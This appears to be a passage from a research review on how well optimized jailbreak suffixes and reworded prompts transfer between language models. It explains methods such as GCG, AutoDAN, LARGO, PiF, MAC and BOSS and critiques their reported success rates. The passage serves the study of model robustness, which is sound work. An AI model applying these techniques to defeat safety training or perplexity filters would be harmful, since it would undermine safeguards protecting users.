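| Gibberish | 1.0 | 40 | 5.0 |
| Readable | 2.0 | 12 | 3.2 |

The fluency-constrained search picks the readable suffix, although the target has a probability of 14% after that suffix and 37% after the gibberish. An unrestricted search could also choose any readable suffix, so requiring fluency can never lower the minimum achievable target loss and usually raises it.

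Zhu and colleagues measured this drawback on three source models. They compared GCG, GCG with a perplexity penalty, and their own method, AutoDAN. Each search used 25 requests, and the table gives average success on 25 others, with the suffix's perplexity in brackets.

| Source model | GCG | GCG with penalty | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (7B) | 96.4% (287,884) | 86.9% (1,143) | 88.0% (12) |
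| Guanaco (7B) | 96.0% (615,979) | 87.2% (287) | 89.3% (42) |
| Pythia (12B) | 100.0% (8,603) | 94.0% (484) | 95.5% (63) |

AutoDAN's suffixes were more predictable than most ordinary user prompts, which had a median perplexity of 126. Requiring readable suffixes lowered the success rate by at most ten points, but these models are easy to jailbreak, and Pythia answered 84% of the requests with no suffix. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaking Llama 2 with readable suffixes remained difficult for their method.

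### Why fluent prompts might transfer better

Papers often claim that fluent prompts are harder to filter out and also transfer better. A filter that rejects high-perplexity text will stop most gibberish suffixes and let fluent ones through, but getting past the filter doesn't show how an unseen model will respond to the prompt.

Fluent suffixes might transfer better because language models learn from similar ordinary text and so respond to it in similar ways. Models have seen few strange token sequences, and their responses to these may depend more on accidents of training. A gibberish suffix could therefore exploit a quirk of its source model, while a fluent one would have to use something that other models also learned. Requiring fluency also leaves fewer suffixes to search, and so less opportunity to overfit to one model.

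Readable prompts can depend on quirks as well, though, as Chang and colleagues found with handwritten templates.

### AutoDAN and AdvPrompter

Two methods are called AutoDAN. The one that Huang and colleagues combined with their refusal penalty evolves handwritten jailbreaks, while Zhu and colleagues' method generates a suffix from scratch, from left to right.

At each position, it first shortlists tokens by combining the gradient of the target loss with the probability that the token comes next in ordinary text. It then computes both objectives exactly for the shortlisted tokens and samples one of the best. The balance between the objectives depends on how many tokens would read well at that position. Many words could follow "she poured the", so the target loss largely determines the choice, whereas almost only "Tower" could follow "the Eiffel", so fluency determines it.

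For the transfer test, they searched on one Vicuna model and tried the suffixes on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| GCG with penalty | 12.2% | 5.0% |
| AutoDAN | 66.1% | 29.4% |

Zhu and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal as a success. Compared with their human labels, this count overstated success by 15% on GPT-3.5 and 9% on GPT-4, which is too little to explain AutoDAN's lead.

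Fluency may not explain the transfer either. AutoDAN's suffixes can be much longer than the GCG suffixes in this test, and many use tricks familiar from handwritten jailbreaks, such as placing the request in an imaginary world or asking for an answer in another language or an elaborate format. The search was not designed to produce these tricks. A suffix has to be readable to set up a fictional scene, but the scene, rather than the readability, may cause the unseen model to comply. In that case, readable text without any such trick would transfer no better than gibberish.

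AdvPrompter trains a second language model to write suffixes. Training alternates between searching for readable suffixes that make the source model likely to produce the target and fine-tuning the writing model on them. The trained model writes a new suffix for any request in a second or two. Paulus and colleagues report that suffixes from a model trained against Vicuna also worked on Mistral and GPT models. They attribute this to each suffix being adapted to its request, unlike a single fixed suffix. Their target loss also gives more weight to the first tokens, which could affect transfer too.

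Li and colleagues later compared four attacks. AdvPrompter produced the most fluent suffixes, with perplexities between 11 and 18, but succeeded on only 2% to 8.5% of requests to the models it trained against. GCG produced the least fluent suffixes and succeeded on 20% to 64%.

### Decoding text from an optimized vector

Li and colleagues' method, LARGO, optimizes a sequence of continuous vectors instead of searching over tokens. It feeds these vectors to the source model in place of a suffix and adjusts them by gradient steps until the target becomes likely. The vectors, known as soft prompts, can't be typed into a chatbot, so LARGO presents them to the same model as a message and asks for a summary, which becomes the suffix. If the suffix fails, LARGO converts its words back into vectors and repeats the process from there.

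LARGO's suffixes look like ordinary paragraphs on unrelated subjects, such as a delivery date or an office software update. Most contain no obvious jailbreak trick, so LARGO tests the fluency hypothesis better than AutoDAN does.

Li and colleagues took the suffixes that had worked on each source model and tried them on three others.

| Searched on → tried on | GCG | LARGO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) → Llama 2 (13B) | 5.13% | 13.10% |
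| Llama 2 (7B) → Phi-3 (4B) | 1.28% | 19.05% |
| Llama 2 (7B) → Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 3.85% | 13.10% |
| Llama 2 (13B) → Llama 2 (7B) | 12.50% | 31.37% |
| Llama 2 (13B) → Phi-3 (4B) | 7.50% | 23.53% |
| Llama 2 (13B) → Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 12.50% | 8.82% |
| Phi-3 (4B) → Llama 2 (7B) | 0.92% | 12.03% |
| Phi-3 (4B) → Llama 2 (13B) | 0.92% | 7.59% |
| Phi-3 (4B) → Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 2.75% | 13.29% |

LARGO leads in eight of the nine cases. These rates exclude requests on which the search failed, so they are higher than rates over all requests would be. They match whole numbers of successful suffixes from the main experiment on AdvBench, the request set from Zou and colleagues. If the data are the same, 31.37% is 32 of 102 suffixes, or 16% of the 200 requests attempted. GCG leads in only one case, with 5 of 40 against LARGO's 9 of 102, which is too close to rank the methods.

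Each method was also tested on a different set of requests. GCG succeeded on fewer requests to the Llama 2 models, and those may have been the easier ones. If so, the comparison favoured GCG, and LARGO's real lead is larger than the measured one. However, GCG had to fill suffixes ten times as long as those in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, which may have hurt its results.

The scoring is lenient, since a reply counted as a success if it repeated keywords from the request and contained no refusal phrase. Some of the printed replies mainly blend the request with the suffix's unrelated subject. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a stricter judge reduced LARGO's success rate from 42% to 28% and GCG's from 39% to 25.5%. Li and colleagues did not report the stricter scores for transfer.

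A control experiment for LARGO tested whether an irrelevant but fluent paragraph is enough to confuse a model, using text decoded from random vectors instead of optimized ones. This text worked on only 2% to 5.5% of requests to the source models, compared with 42% to 79% for LARGO, so optimization matters on those models. The transfer results include neither this control nor success rates for the requests alone, so some of the 13% success rate on Qwen could come from requests it would have answered anyway.

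### Rewording the request

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, attribute the problem to the suffix itself. To measure what they call the *perceived importance* of each word in a request, they follow the request with an unfinished sentence about its intent and record which words the model predicts next. Then they delete one word of the request at a time and measure how much the prediction changes. For example, in "describe a blue teapot", deleting "teapot" would probably change the predicted intent more than deleting "blue".

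In one harmful example, the two most revealing words accounted for 58% of the total importance on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. When Lin and colleagues added a GCG suffix found on that model, the suffix accounted for 63% and the two words for 15%. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the same suffix accounted for only 35% and the two words for 26%. Even on the source model, swapping the two halves of the suffix reduced its share from 63% to 40%. Lin and colleagues call this *distributional dependency*, meaning that the suffix distracts the model only with a particular set of parameters and a particular word order.

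Perceived-importance Flatten (PiF) replaces words in the request instead of adding an optimized suffix. At each step, it picks a word that matters little to the predicted intent and considers substitutes that fit the context. It keeps the substitute that changes the prediction most while roughly preserving the sentence's meaning. Repeating this spreads importance more evenly over the words of the request. The search can run on BERT, an older model that fills in missing words and has no safety training.

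The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench. The PAIR attack uses one language model to write and revise readable jailbreak prompts. Both GCG and PAIR searched for prompts using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Unseen model | GCG | PAIR | PiF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13B) | 1.4% | 56.2% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.7% | 67.3% | 100.0% |
| Vicuna (13B) | 92.3% | 79.6% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 85.6% | 97.7% |
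| o1-preview | 43.3% | 72.1% | 93.1% |

These figures overstate how well PiF transfers, because it queried the target model an average of 2.9 times and could stop when a version of the prompt worked. With only one query allowed, its success rate on Llama 2 fell from 100% to 72.7%. This figure is the closest to strict transfer, and it is still far above GCG's 1.4%.

The measure of success is also weak, because it counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. When GPT-4 also had to judge the reply harmful, PiF's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 97.7% to 63.6%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PiF's success rate was 79.4%, but the average harmfulness was 1.74 on a scale where 1 is a refusal and 2 is a warning or general information. If the failures all scored 1, the replies counted as successes averaged about 1.9.

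The example prompts printed in the paper contain substituted words, labels for the two speakers, and the start of an affirmative reply. In one example, the only substitution is a near-synonym for the last word of the request. The start of the reply could account for much of the prompts' success, but the main comparison doesn't include prompts that combine the original wording with the labels and the start of a reply.

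PiF also doesn't isolate the effect of fluency. Its substitutes need not be synonyms (the paper's own illustration replaces "to" with "the"), and a perplexity limit reduced its success on Llama 2 from 100% to 69.4%. Lin and colleagues report that perceived importance changed about seven times as much between models for GCG's prompts as for PiF's, but they summed the changes over all tokens, which alone gives longer prompts a higher total.

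### Gibberish that transferred

Gibberish suffixes can transfer to other models, which suggests that they don't work only through the quirks of their source model. The best single suffixes of Zou and colleagues worked on more than a third of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and AmpleGCG-Plus, which also generates gibberish, did well on GPT-3.5 with many attempts. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) reports that ATLA's suffixes, which consist largely of formatting tokens, transferred from Vicuna to Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

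The GCG results of Lin and colleagues don't fit the hypothesis neatly either. Suffixes from the smaller Llama 2 model succeeded more often on GPT-4 and o1-preview than on the larger Llama 2, which is the tested model most closely related to the source and should be the most likely to share its quirks. But the larger Llama 2 may refuse more firmly, and counting refusal phrases probably inflates the results for the OpenAI models.

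These cases rule out the strongest form of the hypothesis. Fluent prompts could still transfer better on average.

### The same fluency limit for every attack

Comparisons between fluent and gibberish attacks are usually uneven because only the fluent attacks have to produce readable text. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) applied the same perplexity limit to all attacks. They computed perplexity from counts of adjacent token pairs in a trillion tokens of text, so that it would not depend on any particular language model. If "hot" appears 1,000 times and "tea" follows it 50 times, the probability of "tea" after "hot" is about 0.05. Every stretch of eight tokens in a prompt had to stay under a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text meets.

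They then adapted five attacks to search within the limit and ran them directly on ten open models, using 300 HarmBench requests. AutoDAN here is the method that evolves handwritten jailbreaks. BEAST builds a suffix from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and PRS adds a suffix found by random search to a handwritten template.

| Attack | Average success without the limit | Average success within the limit |
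|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

PRS and GCG, the two attacks that normally produce gibberish, still outperformed the three designed to be readable. Some of PRS's lead comes from the template, which GCG lacks. GCG's lead over AutoDAN is small, and AutoDAN did better on four of the ten models.

The limit is also very loose. It stops a search from using token pairs that almost never occur, but it doesn't require sentences. A suffix that PRS found for Llama 2 within the limit is still a jumble of mostly English words. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about fluent prompts, and it provides no evidence about transfer because it comes from a test of direct attacks.

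### Whether any study varied fluency alone

None of the comparisons between GCG and AutoDAN, AdvPrompter, LARGO or PiF changed only the fluency of the prompt. Two other comparisons come closer.

Zhu and colleagues tested GCG with and without a perplexity penalty, keeping the search procedure, suffix length and source model the same. Adding the penalty lowered success on GPT-3.5 from 16.7% to 12.2% and raised it on GPT-4 from zero to 5.0%. These changes are small and in opposite directions, so they give no sign of a general benefit. But the penalty didn't make the suffixes fluent. Their average perplexity on Vicuna was still about nine times the median for user prompts, because GCG shortlists tokens by gradient alone and few readable ones reach the stage where the penalty applies.

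The other comes from a further experiment by Boreiko and colleagues, who tightened their limit in steps and ran GCG and PRS on Llama 2 at each step, using 50 requests. Success on the source model fell considerably. When the limit rejected 5% of ordinary text, even PRS succeeded on at most about 25% of requests. They then tried the lowest-loss prompts on several GPT models and two large open models. On most of these, the transfer rate was about as high under tight limits as under loose ones.

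Boreiko and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit may lead the search to features that generalize well, since success on unseen models held up while success on the source model fell. This is the best available evidence for the hypothesis, but it shows at most that fluency made up for weaker optimization, not that it raised the transfer rate. For PRS, a simpler explanation is that the handwritten template may account for most of the success on unseen models, in which case the rate would stay flat whatever the suffix looked like.

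A more decisive experiment would use one search method with no template and vary only the fluency weight, up to values that produce normal prose. It would compare suffixes that are equally successful on the source model, since a fluent suffix might otherwise transfer less only because it is weaker. It would also need to separate fluency from meaning, because a search for readable text can produce role play even when nobody specifies it. LARGO's irrelevant paragraphs would suit this purpose if someone also tested the paragraphs decoded from random vectors on the unseen models.

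## Momentum and other search rules taken from image attacks

A search can also change how it chooses each step while keeping the text and the target string the same. Several rules for doing this come from attacks on image classifiers, where they made altered images fool unseen models more often. In language models, they have mainly made the search faster or more successful on the source model, and there is much less evidence that they improve transfer.

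### Why momentum helped with images

An attack on an image classifier changes the image in many small steps, each guided by the gradient of a substitute model. In 2018, Dong and colleagues added momentum, so that each step follows a running average of gradients instead of only the latest one. The resulting images transferred better.

The usual explanation is that each gradient has two parts. One reflects features that many classifiers use and stays fairly steady from one step to the next. The other reflects irregularities of the substitute model and changes direction as the image changes. Averaging largely cancels the second part, so the search is less likely to settle on an image that fools only the substitute model.

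### Momentum in GCG

Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, applied this idea to GCG. Their method, MAC (Momentum Accelerated GCG), shortlists replacement tokens with a running average m instead of the latest gradient g:

mₜ = μ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − μ) gₜ

The parameter μ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight past gradients get. At μ = 0, the method is ordinary GCG.

Take the gradient's entry for putting "kettle" in the third position, and suppose it is 1, −0.8 and 1 in three successive steps. A positive entry means that "kettle" should raise the loss, and a negative one means that it should lower it. MAC sets the average to the first gradient before it starts, so with μ = 0.5 the calculation is:

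| Step | Latest gradient | Running average |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55 |

In the second step, "kettle" looks promising under GCG but not under MAC, whose average stays positive throughout. The starting value matters in such a short run. If the average had started at zero, it would have been −0.15 in the second step, and "kettle" would have looked promising under MAC too.

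Momentum should help less here than in image attacks, for two reasons. A small step barely changes an image, so the previous gradient is still roughly right, but replacing a token can change the gradient at every other position, so the average may include gradients that no longer apply. The average also has less influence on the outcome, because it determines how the image changes in an image attack but only which replacements reach the shortlist in MAC. MAC then picks the replacement with the lowest exact loss on the source model, even if it exploits a quirk of that model.

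### What MAC improved

Zhang and Wei tested MAC on Vicuna and Mistral models with seven billion parameters, using 100 requests and only 20 rounds of search. They counted a reply as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase.

Momentum made little difference when a separate suffix was optimized for each request. At the setting Zhang and Wei favour, the success rate rose from 75.0% to 76.0% on Vicuna and from 83.8% to 87.2% on Mistral. Although momentum is meant to speed up the search, the average number of steps fell by less than 2% on both models.

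The gains were larger when one suffix had to work for many requests. Average success rose from 38.1% to 48.6% on Vicuna, though only from 58.7% to 61.9% on Mistral. The Vicuna figures come from five runs per method, with standard deviations of 9 and 15 points, so chance could explain the difference. Zhang and Wei also report the highest success rate reached at any point in a run, which rose from 72.7% to 86.1% on Vicuna. But finding that point requires testing suffixes throughout the search on the same requests used for the final score.

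The baseline in this experiment may also be weaker than the usual GCG of Zou and colleagues, which adds up the gradients from several requests. The multi-request version of MAC works through the requests one at a time and carries its gradient average from one to the next. Without momentum, each shortlist depends on a single request. Momentum may therefore have helped mostly by restoring some of the averaging across requests.

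For the transfer test, Zhang and Wei took the best suffixes from each model and tried them on the other.

| Searched on → tried on | No suffix | GCG | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral → Vicuna | 3.0% | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| Vicuna → Mistral | 42.5% | 46.0% | 51.3% |

Momentum added 1.0 point on Vicuna and 5.3 points on Mistral, where ΔASR rose from 3.5 to 8.8 points, a large relative gain from a very small base. Zhang and Wei don't report the spread between runs for these figures and didn't test a closed model. The results are compatible with a small benefit for transfer or with none.

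### Correcting the gradient

*Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) borrows two other techniques from image attacks, because both kinds of attack rely on an unreliable gradient. In a transfer attack on images, the attacker needs the target model's gradient but has only the substitute's. In GCG, the gradient does not reliably predict the effect of replacing a token. A correction that works for one problem might therefore work for the other.

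The techniques therefore serve a different purpose in GCG than in image attacks, where they narrow the gap between two models. Li and colleagues use them to make the gradient better match the real effect that replacing a token has on a single model, and they describe success on that model as their main aim.

One of the techniques changes how the gradient passes through the network's layers. A language model consists of a series of blocks, and each block adds something to its input and passes on the sum:

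output = z + R(z)

Here z is the block's input and R is the block's computation, called the residual module. The skip connection carries z forward unchanged. To calculate a gradient, a program works backwards through the blocks and adds the gradients from the two paths. Language SGM (LSGM), named after the Skip Gradient Method for images, multiplies the residual module's gradient by a number γ below 1 and does not change the skip connection's gradient.

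Suppose a single number passes through two blocks whose residual modules have derivatives of −0.6 and −0.5. The correct overall derivative is (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. If γ is 0.5, the method halves the modules' derivatives and gets (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.25) = 0.525. That is wrong for a tiny change in the input, but it may better predict the effect of changing a whole token.

Li and colleagues found that the two parts of the gradient pointed in conflicting directions in most blocks of Llama 2 and partly cancelled each other. To test which path carries the suffix's effect, they changed a token, recorded the new values on both paths, and put the values from one path into the calculation for the original prompt. The loss changed much more when they replaced the skip connection's values. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the skip connection carries the combined output of all earlier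 blocks and would probably matter more in any such test. Shrinking the gradient from the skip connection, instead of the other part, reduced the success rate to zero, which is more convincing evidence.

### Using intermediate activations

The other technique, the Intermediate Level Attack, first runs an ordinary image attack and records how it changes the activations at a middle layer. It then searches for an image that pushes those activations further in the same direction.

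When Li and colleagues applied this method unchanged to GCG, the share of suffixes that made Llama 2 produce the exact target fell from 54% to 44%. To find out why, they varied the suffixes at random and measured how well movement in the recorded direction predicted the loss. The correlation was at most 0.5 at every layer, while the correlation for the ordinary gradient at the same layer was above 0.8 from the middle of the network onwards.

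For several individual tokens of the target string, however, the recorded direction predicted the loss better than the gradient did. Li and colleagues therefore use the recorded direction at only one token and one layer, and keep the normal gradient everywhere else. They call this version Language ILA (LILA). It also needs no preliminary attack, because it compares the current activation with the one at the start of the search.

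For example, suppose the activation was (0, 0) at the start and is now (3, 4). The direction back to the start is (−3, −4), which has length 5. If the normal gradient at that point has length 2, LILA replaces it with (−1.2, −1.6), which has the same length but points back towards the start. It points that way because a gradient points towards higher loss, and the loss was higher at the start.

These corrections make the shortlist more accurate, so the search can test fewer candidates. The table shows results for 100 requests to the smaller Llama 2 model, each with its own suffix.

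| Method | Exact target string | Harmful answer | Minutes per suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, usual number of candidates | 60% | 44% | 85 |
| GCG, few candidates | 54% | 38% | 3 |
| LSGM, few candidates | 72% | 62% | 3 |
| LILA, few candidates | 70% | 59% | 3 |
| LSGM and LILA, few candidates | 87% | 68% | 3 |

On Llama 2, the combination did much better than GCG in far less time. On Mistral, when both methods tested few candidates, the combination had a 93% success rate and GCG had 74%. GCG reached 92% with its usual number of candidates, so the better gradient mostly saved computation on that model.

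Li and colleagues also ran each method ten times to find suffixes that work for many requests. On Llama 2, average success rose from 27% with GCG to 60% with the combined method. Success rates for single suffixes ranged from 0.4% to 56% with GCG and from 35% to 87% with the combined method, so a comparison of one suffix from each could have shown anything from a large improvement to a decline.

They then tried suffixes found on Llama 2 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 100 requests that they had not used in the search.

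| Method | Average of ten suffixes | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 38.3% | 24% | 48% |
| LSGM and LILA | 45.2% | 35% | 81% |

The average gain was 34 points on the source model but only 7 on the unseen one, and about half of that smaller gain came from a single suffix. Without each method's best suffix, the averages fall to 37.2% and 41.2%. This is some evidence of better transfer, and it is more informative than most results of this kind because the search was repeated ten times. But the test covers only one unseen model and doesn't separate the effects of LSGM and LILA.

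### Small steps on token probabilities

Another method borrowed from image attacks makes the suffix continuous during the search. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) replaces the token at each position with a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The search can then adjust these probabilities gradually, much as an image attack adjusts pixels.

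The update rule is exponentiated gradient descent. If p(v) is the current probability of token v, g(v) is its gradient, and η sets the size of the step, the new probability is

p′(v) = p(v) × exp(−η g(v)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a position has three possible tokens, "kettle", "saucer" and "spoon", each with a probability of one third. Their gradients are −1, 0 and 1, and η is 1. The rule multiplies the three probabilities by 2.72, 1 and 0.37, and after rescaling they are 67%, 24% and 9%. Probabilities can't become negative under this rule, so the search never needs to correct them.

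A chatbot can't receive a mixture of tokens, so after each step the method takes the most probable token at every position, computes the loss of the resulting suffix, and keeps the best suffix so far. It also adds terms to the loss that favour mixtures dominated by one token, so that this conversion changes the suffix less. Biswas and colleagues use the Adam optimizer, which includes momentum, but they didn't test what momentum contributes.

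The tests used 50 requests from each of four public sets and counted an answer as harmful only if two judge models agreed. In direct attacks with the same number of steps, the method succeeded on 20.5% of requests to Llama 2, compared with 13.5% for GCG, and on 60.0% of requests to Mistral, compared with 49.5% for GCG. It also ran much faster than GCG. Later tests applied suffixes found on Llama 2 and Vicuna to other models.

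| Tried on | Searched on Llama 2 | Searched on Vicuna | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | | 16.5% | 20.5% |
| Vicuna | 23.0% | | 31.5% |
| Falcon | 20.5% | 24.5% | 50.5% |
| Mistral | 47.0% | 49.0% | 60.0% |
| MPT | 26.5% | 29.0% | 45.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 21.0% | 20.0% | not possible |

The source model made almost no difference. The two success rates differ by at most four points on each of the four models that received suffixes from both sources. The method may find suffixes that exploit widely shared weaknesses, or the rates may mostly reflect how readily each model answers such requests without a suffix. Biswas and colleagues report neither the success rate without a suffix nor the transfer rate of GCG, so their results can't distinguish these explanations. In Zhang and Wei's tests, which used different requests and scoring, a Mistral model gave no stock refusal to 42.5% of harmful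 requests without any suffix.

Biswas and colleagues report that their suffixes had only limited success on GPT-4o-mini and several Claude models. They suggest that newer safety training or architectures may make models more resistant.

### The same compute for every method

Papers on new search rules usually compare them with GCG at its default settings. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents wrote new search algorithms, implemented 33 published methods and compared them using the same amount of compute for each. The task was to find a 15-token string that, without any accompanying request, made a model output ten randomly chosen tokens.

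Random targets test how well a method lowers the loss, because the search gets no help from the target's meaning or from a model's tendency to continue after "Sure". The researchers also removed jailbreak-specific features, such as the refusal penalty in *TAO-Attack*, and used the standard token-forcing loss for every method.

In this comparison, "I-GCG" refers to the work of Li and colleagues, and "MC-GCG" refers to the method by Jia and colleagues that *TAO-Attack* and other papers call I-GCG. The comparison also includes SM-GCG, a 2025 method by Gu and colleagues that uses spatial momentum. In image attacks, spatial momentum averages gradients over several altered copies of the current image, while ordinary momentum averages them over past steps.

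The table gives the mean loss over five open models, on targets not used in tuning. For the last column, an automated program adjusted each method's settings on a Qwen model.

| Method | Name in *Claudini* | Default settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| MAC | MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| LSGM | I-GCG-LSGM | 3.23 | 2.97 |
| LILA | I-GCG-LILA | 4.92 | not reported |
| LSGM and LILA, apparently | I-GCG | 3.43 | 2.51 |
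| Spatial momentum | SM-GCG | 5.71 | 4.24 |
| I-GCG of Jia and colleagues | MC-GCG | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| Shortlisting rule of *TAO-Attack* | TAO | 3.26 | 3.46 |

The size of these figures suggests they are averages per token. If so, GCG's 4.43 means the model gives each correct token a probability of about 1%, and LSGM's 3.23 corresponds to about 4%. Most of these searches were still far from making the model produce the target.

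Tuning lowered GCG's loss by 1.17, about as much as adding LSGM did at default settings, so much of a new rule's advantage over untuned GCG could come from better settings. Part of the advantage remains when both methods are tuned. MAC's loss is still about 0.5 lower than GCG's, and the loss for Li and colleagues' full method is 0.75 lower. Momentum does seem to help lower the loss, although Zhang and Wei's own results for single requests showed little benefit.

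Results varied widely between models. SM-GCG's poor average comes almost entirely from one Gemma model, on which its loss was 12.62, compared with 5.04 for GCG. On the other four models, SM-GCG averaged 3.98 and GCG averaged 4.28. LILA did worse than GCG on every model except Llama 2, the model Li and colleagues studied when designing it. They had also adapted LILA to ordinary target phrases, so random tokens may put it at a disadvantage.

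The agents' best algorithms reached a mean loss of 1.85, mostly by recombining parts of published methods, including LSGM. The researchers say these algorithms transfer to new models, but each one runs a new search on the model under attack.

Nobody tested the suffixes from this comparison on a second model, so the ranking can't show which method transfers best, and it may not even be a rough guide. RAILS, the method without gradients, had a mean loss of 13.01, among the worst in the comparison. Yet Nurlanov and colleagues reported more successes for RAILS than for GCG on GPT-3.5, helped by its final selection stage and its 20 attempts per request. *Claudini* notes that a method can do badly on random targets because it depends on features that were removed for the comparison.

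### Lower loss without better transfer

A search can even lower its source loss while its suffixes get worse on unseen models. In the four-model run by Zou and colleagues, transfer declined in the second half, while the source loss was flattening out after a steep fall. The early changes may have exploited weaknesses that many models share, and the later ones may have fitted the suffix more closely to the four source models. The decline in this single run could be partly chance, but it casts doubt on their rule of keeping the suffix with the lowest loss.

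Ending the search before transfer declines would be difficult because the source loss doesn't show when the decline starts. Researchers would have to test suffixes on other models during the search, and those models would then no longer count as unseen.

Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, question both the long search and the use of average loss. Their method, BOSS, makes several short runs, continues the most promising ones, and picks a final suffix from everything it has found. It takes about as many search steps in total as a single long run. Each run can use GCG or a related method.

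BOSS also changes how to judge a suffix that has to work for many requests. A very low loss on easy requests can hide a high loss on hard ones. Suppose two suffixes have these losses on four harmless requests:

| Suffix | Losses | Average | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| B | 1.0, 1.0, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Suffix A has the lower average loss, but it barely lowers the loss on the last request. Xiao and colleagues call the average over the worst requests the *tail-focused adversarial loss*, and suffix B has the lower value on this measure. BOSS first sets aside suffixes that reach a reasonably low loss on too few requests, then ranks the rest by a combination of the ordinary average and the tail-focused loss.

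The tests used Llama 2 as the source model, 200 HarmBench requests and three runs per method. The table's middle column shows a version of BOSS that makes the same short runs but picks the final suffix by its average source loss. Each cell gives the success rate on Llama 2, followed by the average for seven unseen models.

| Search method | One long run | Short runs, lowest average loss | Full BOSS |
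|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7% / 52.7% | 55.0% / 56.2% | 78.7% / 68.7% |
| I-GCG of Jia and colleagues | 29.8% / 54.6% | 51.8% / 55.6% | 66.8% / 70.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | 64.3% / 58.8% | 76.8% / 58.7% | 82.7% / 73.5% |

These averages are calculated from the paper's results for individual models. They differ by up to about five points from the averages printed in the paper, which does not explain the difference.

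When the final suffix was chosen by average loss, the short runs raised success on the source model by 11 to 22 points. Success on unseen models changed by less than four points, and did not improve for the method of Yang and colleagues. Changing only the rule for choosing the final suffix then added 12 to 15 points on unseen models. The search had already found suffixes that transferred better, but choosing by average loss had not selected them. The new rule also raised success on the source model, so average loss was a poor way to choose suffixes there too.

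The absolute rates are partly due to the prompt, which also tells the model how to begin its reply. Like Yang and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues didn't test this instruction without a searched string. Every method used the same prompt, so it doesn't explain the differences between them. Xiao and colleagues also used results from the seven unseen models to justify how many short runs they made. If those results influenced the choice, the models were not strictly unseen.

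BOSS also helped in a second set of searches, on a Yi model, where it raised GCG's average success rate on unseen models from 43.1% to 63.4%. Success on Llama 2 rose from 6.5% to 17.0% with GCG, but only from 2.5% to 3.0% with the method of Yang and colleagues. The table's caption describes the standard deviations as placeholders, so readers can't tell how much the runs varied. This also suggests that nobody fully checked the table before publication.

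The new selection rule still relies entirely on the source model, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail on models that differ greatly from the source. But their results and the four-model run by Zou and colleagues both support the conclusion that a lower loss on the source model is not evidence of better transfer. Researchers can therefore tell whether a new search rule improves transfer only by running it several times and testing the finished suffixes on unseen models.

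## Which gains survive independent tests

Most of the transfer results described so far come from each method's developers, who also chose the source models, the judge and the baseline version of GCG. Independent tests are fewer and mostly cover plain GCG. They confirm that suffixes can transfer, but much less consistently than the 2023 results suggested. They also show that the way researchers count successes can change results by as much as the gains reported for many newer methods.

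### Repeating the 2023 experiment

Meade and colleagues ran the first large check in April 2024. They first reproduced parts of the original experiment using its scoring rule, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Suffixes optimized jointly on the Vicuna and Guanaco models did about as well on four open models as Zou and colleagues had reported. Transfer to GPT-3.5 also held up, but the suffixes transferred little to GPT-4. The 2023 results were therefore real, but it was still unclear how widely they applied.

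Meade and colleagues changed the test in three ways. They took their requests from a smaller selection of AdvBench with fewer near-duplicates, and ran the prompt search on 25 of them. They replaced the phrase check with Llama Guard, an open model that classifies replies as harmful or harmless. They also added target models whose developers had used preference-based training for safety. The full set had 13 open models, including six preference-trained ones, with two each from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families.

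They ran three searches on each of three source sets from the 2023 paper and averaged ΔASR over the three resulting suffixes. Suffixes from two of the sets transferred somewhat to MPT-7B-Chat, and those from the Vicuna-only sets transferred somewhat to Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one of the Starling models, the mean ΔASR was zero. Because ΔASR counts negative values as zero, a mean of zero implies that none of the suffixes raised the rate of harmful answers.

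The source models in this test are easy to jailbreak, so Meade and colleagues also searched for suffixes on the preference-trained models, using six models singly and three pairs from the same family. None produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Suffixes didn't transfer reliably between the smaller and larger Llama 2 models in either direction. In later papers that used GCG as a baseline, Li and colleagues and Lin and colleagues also measured low success rates from the smaller Llama 2 to the larger one, 5% and 1.4% respectively.

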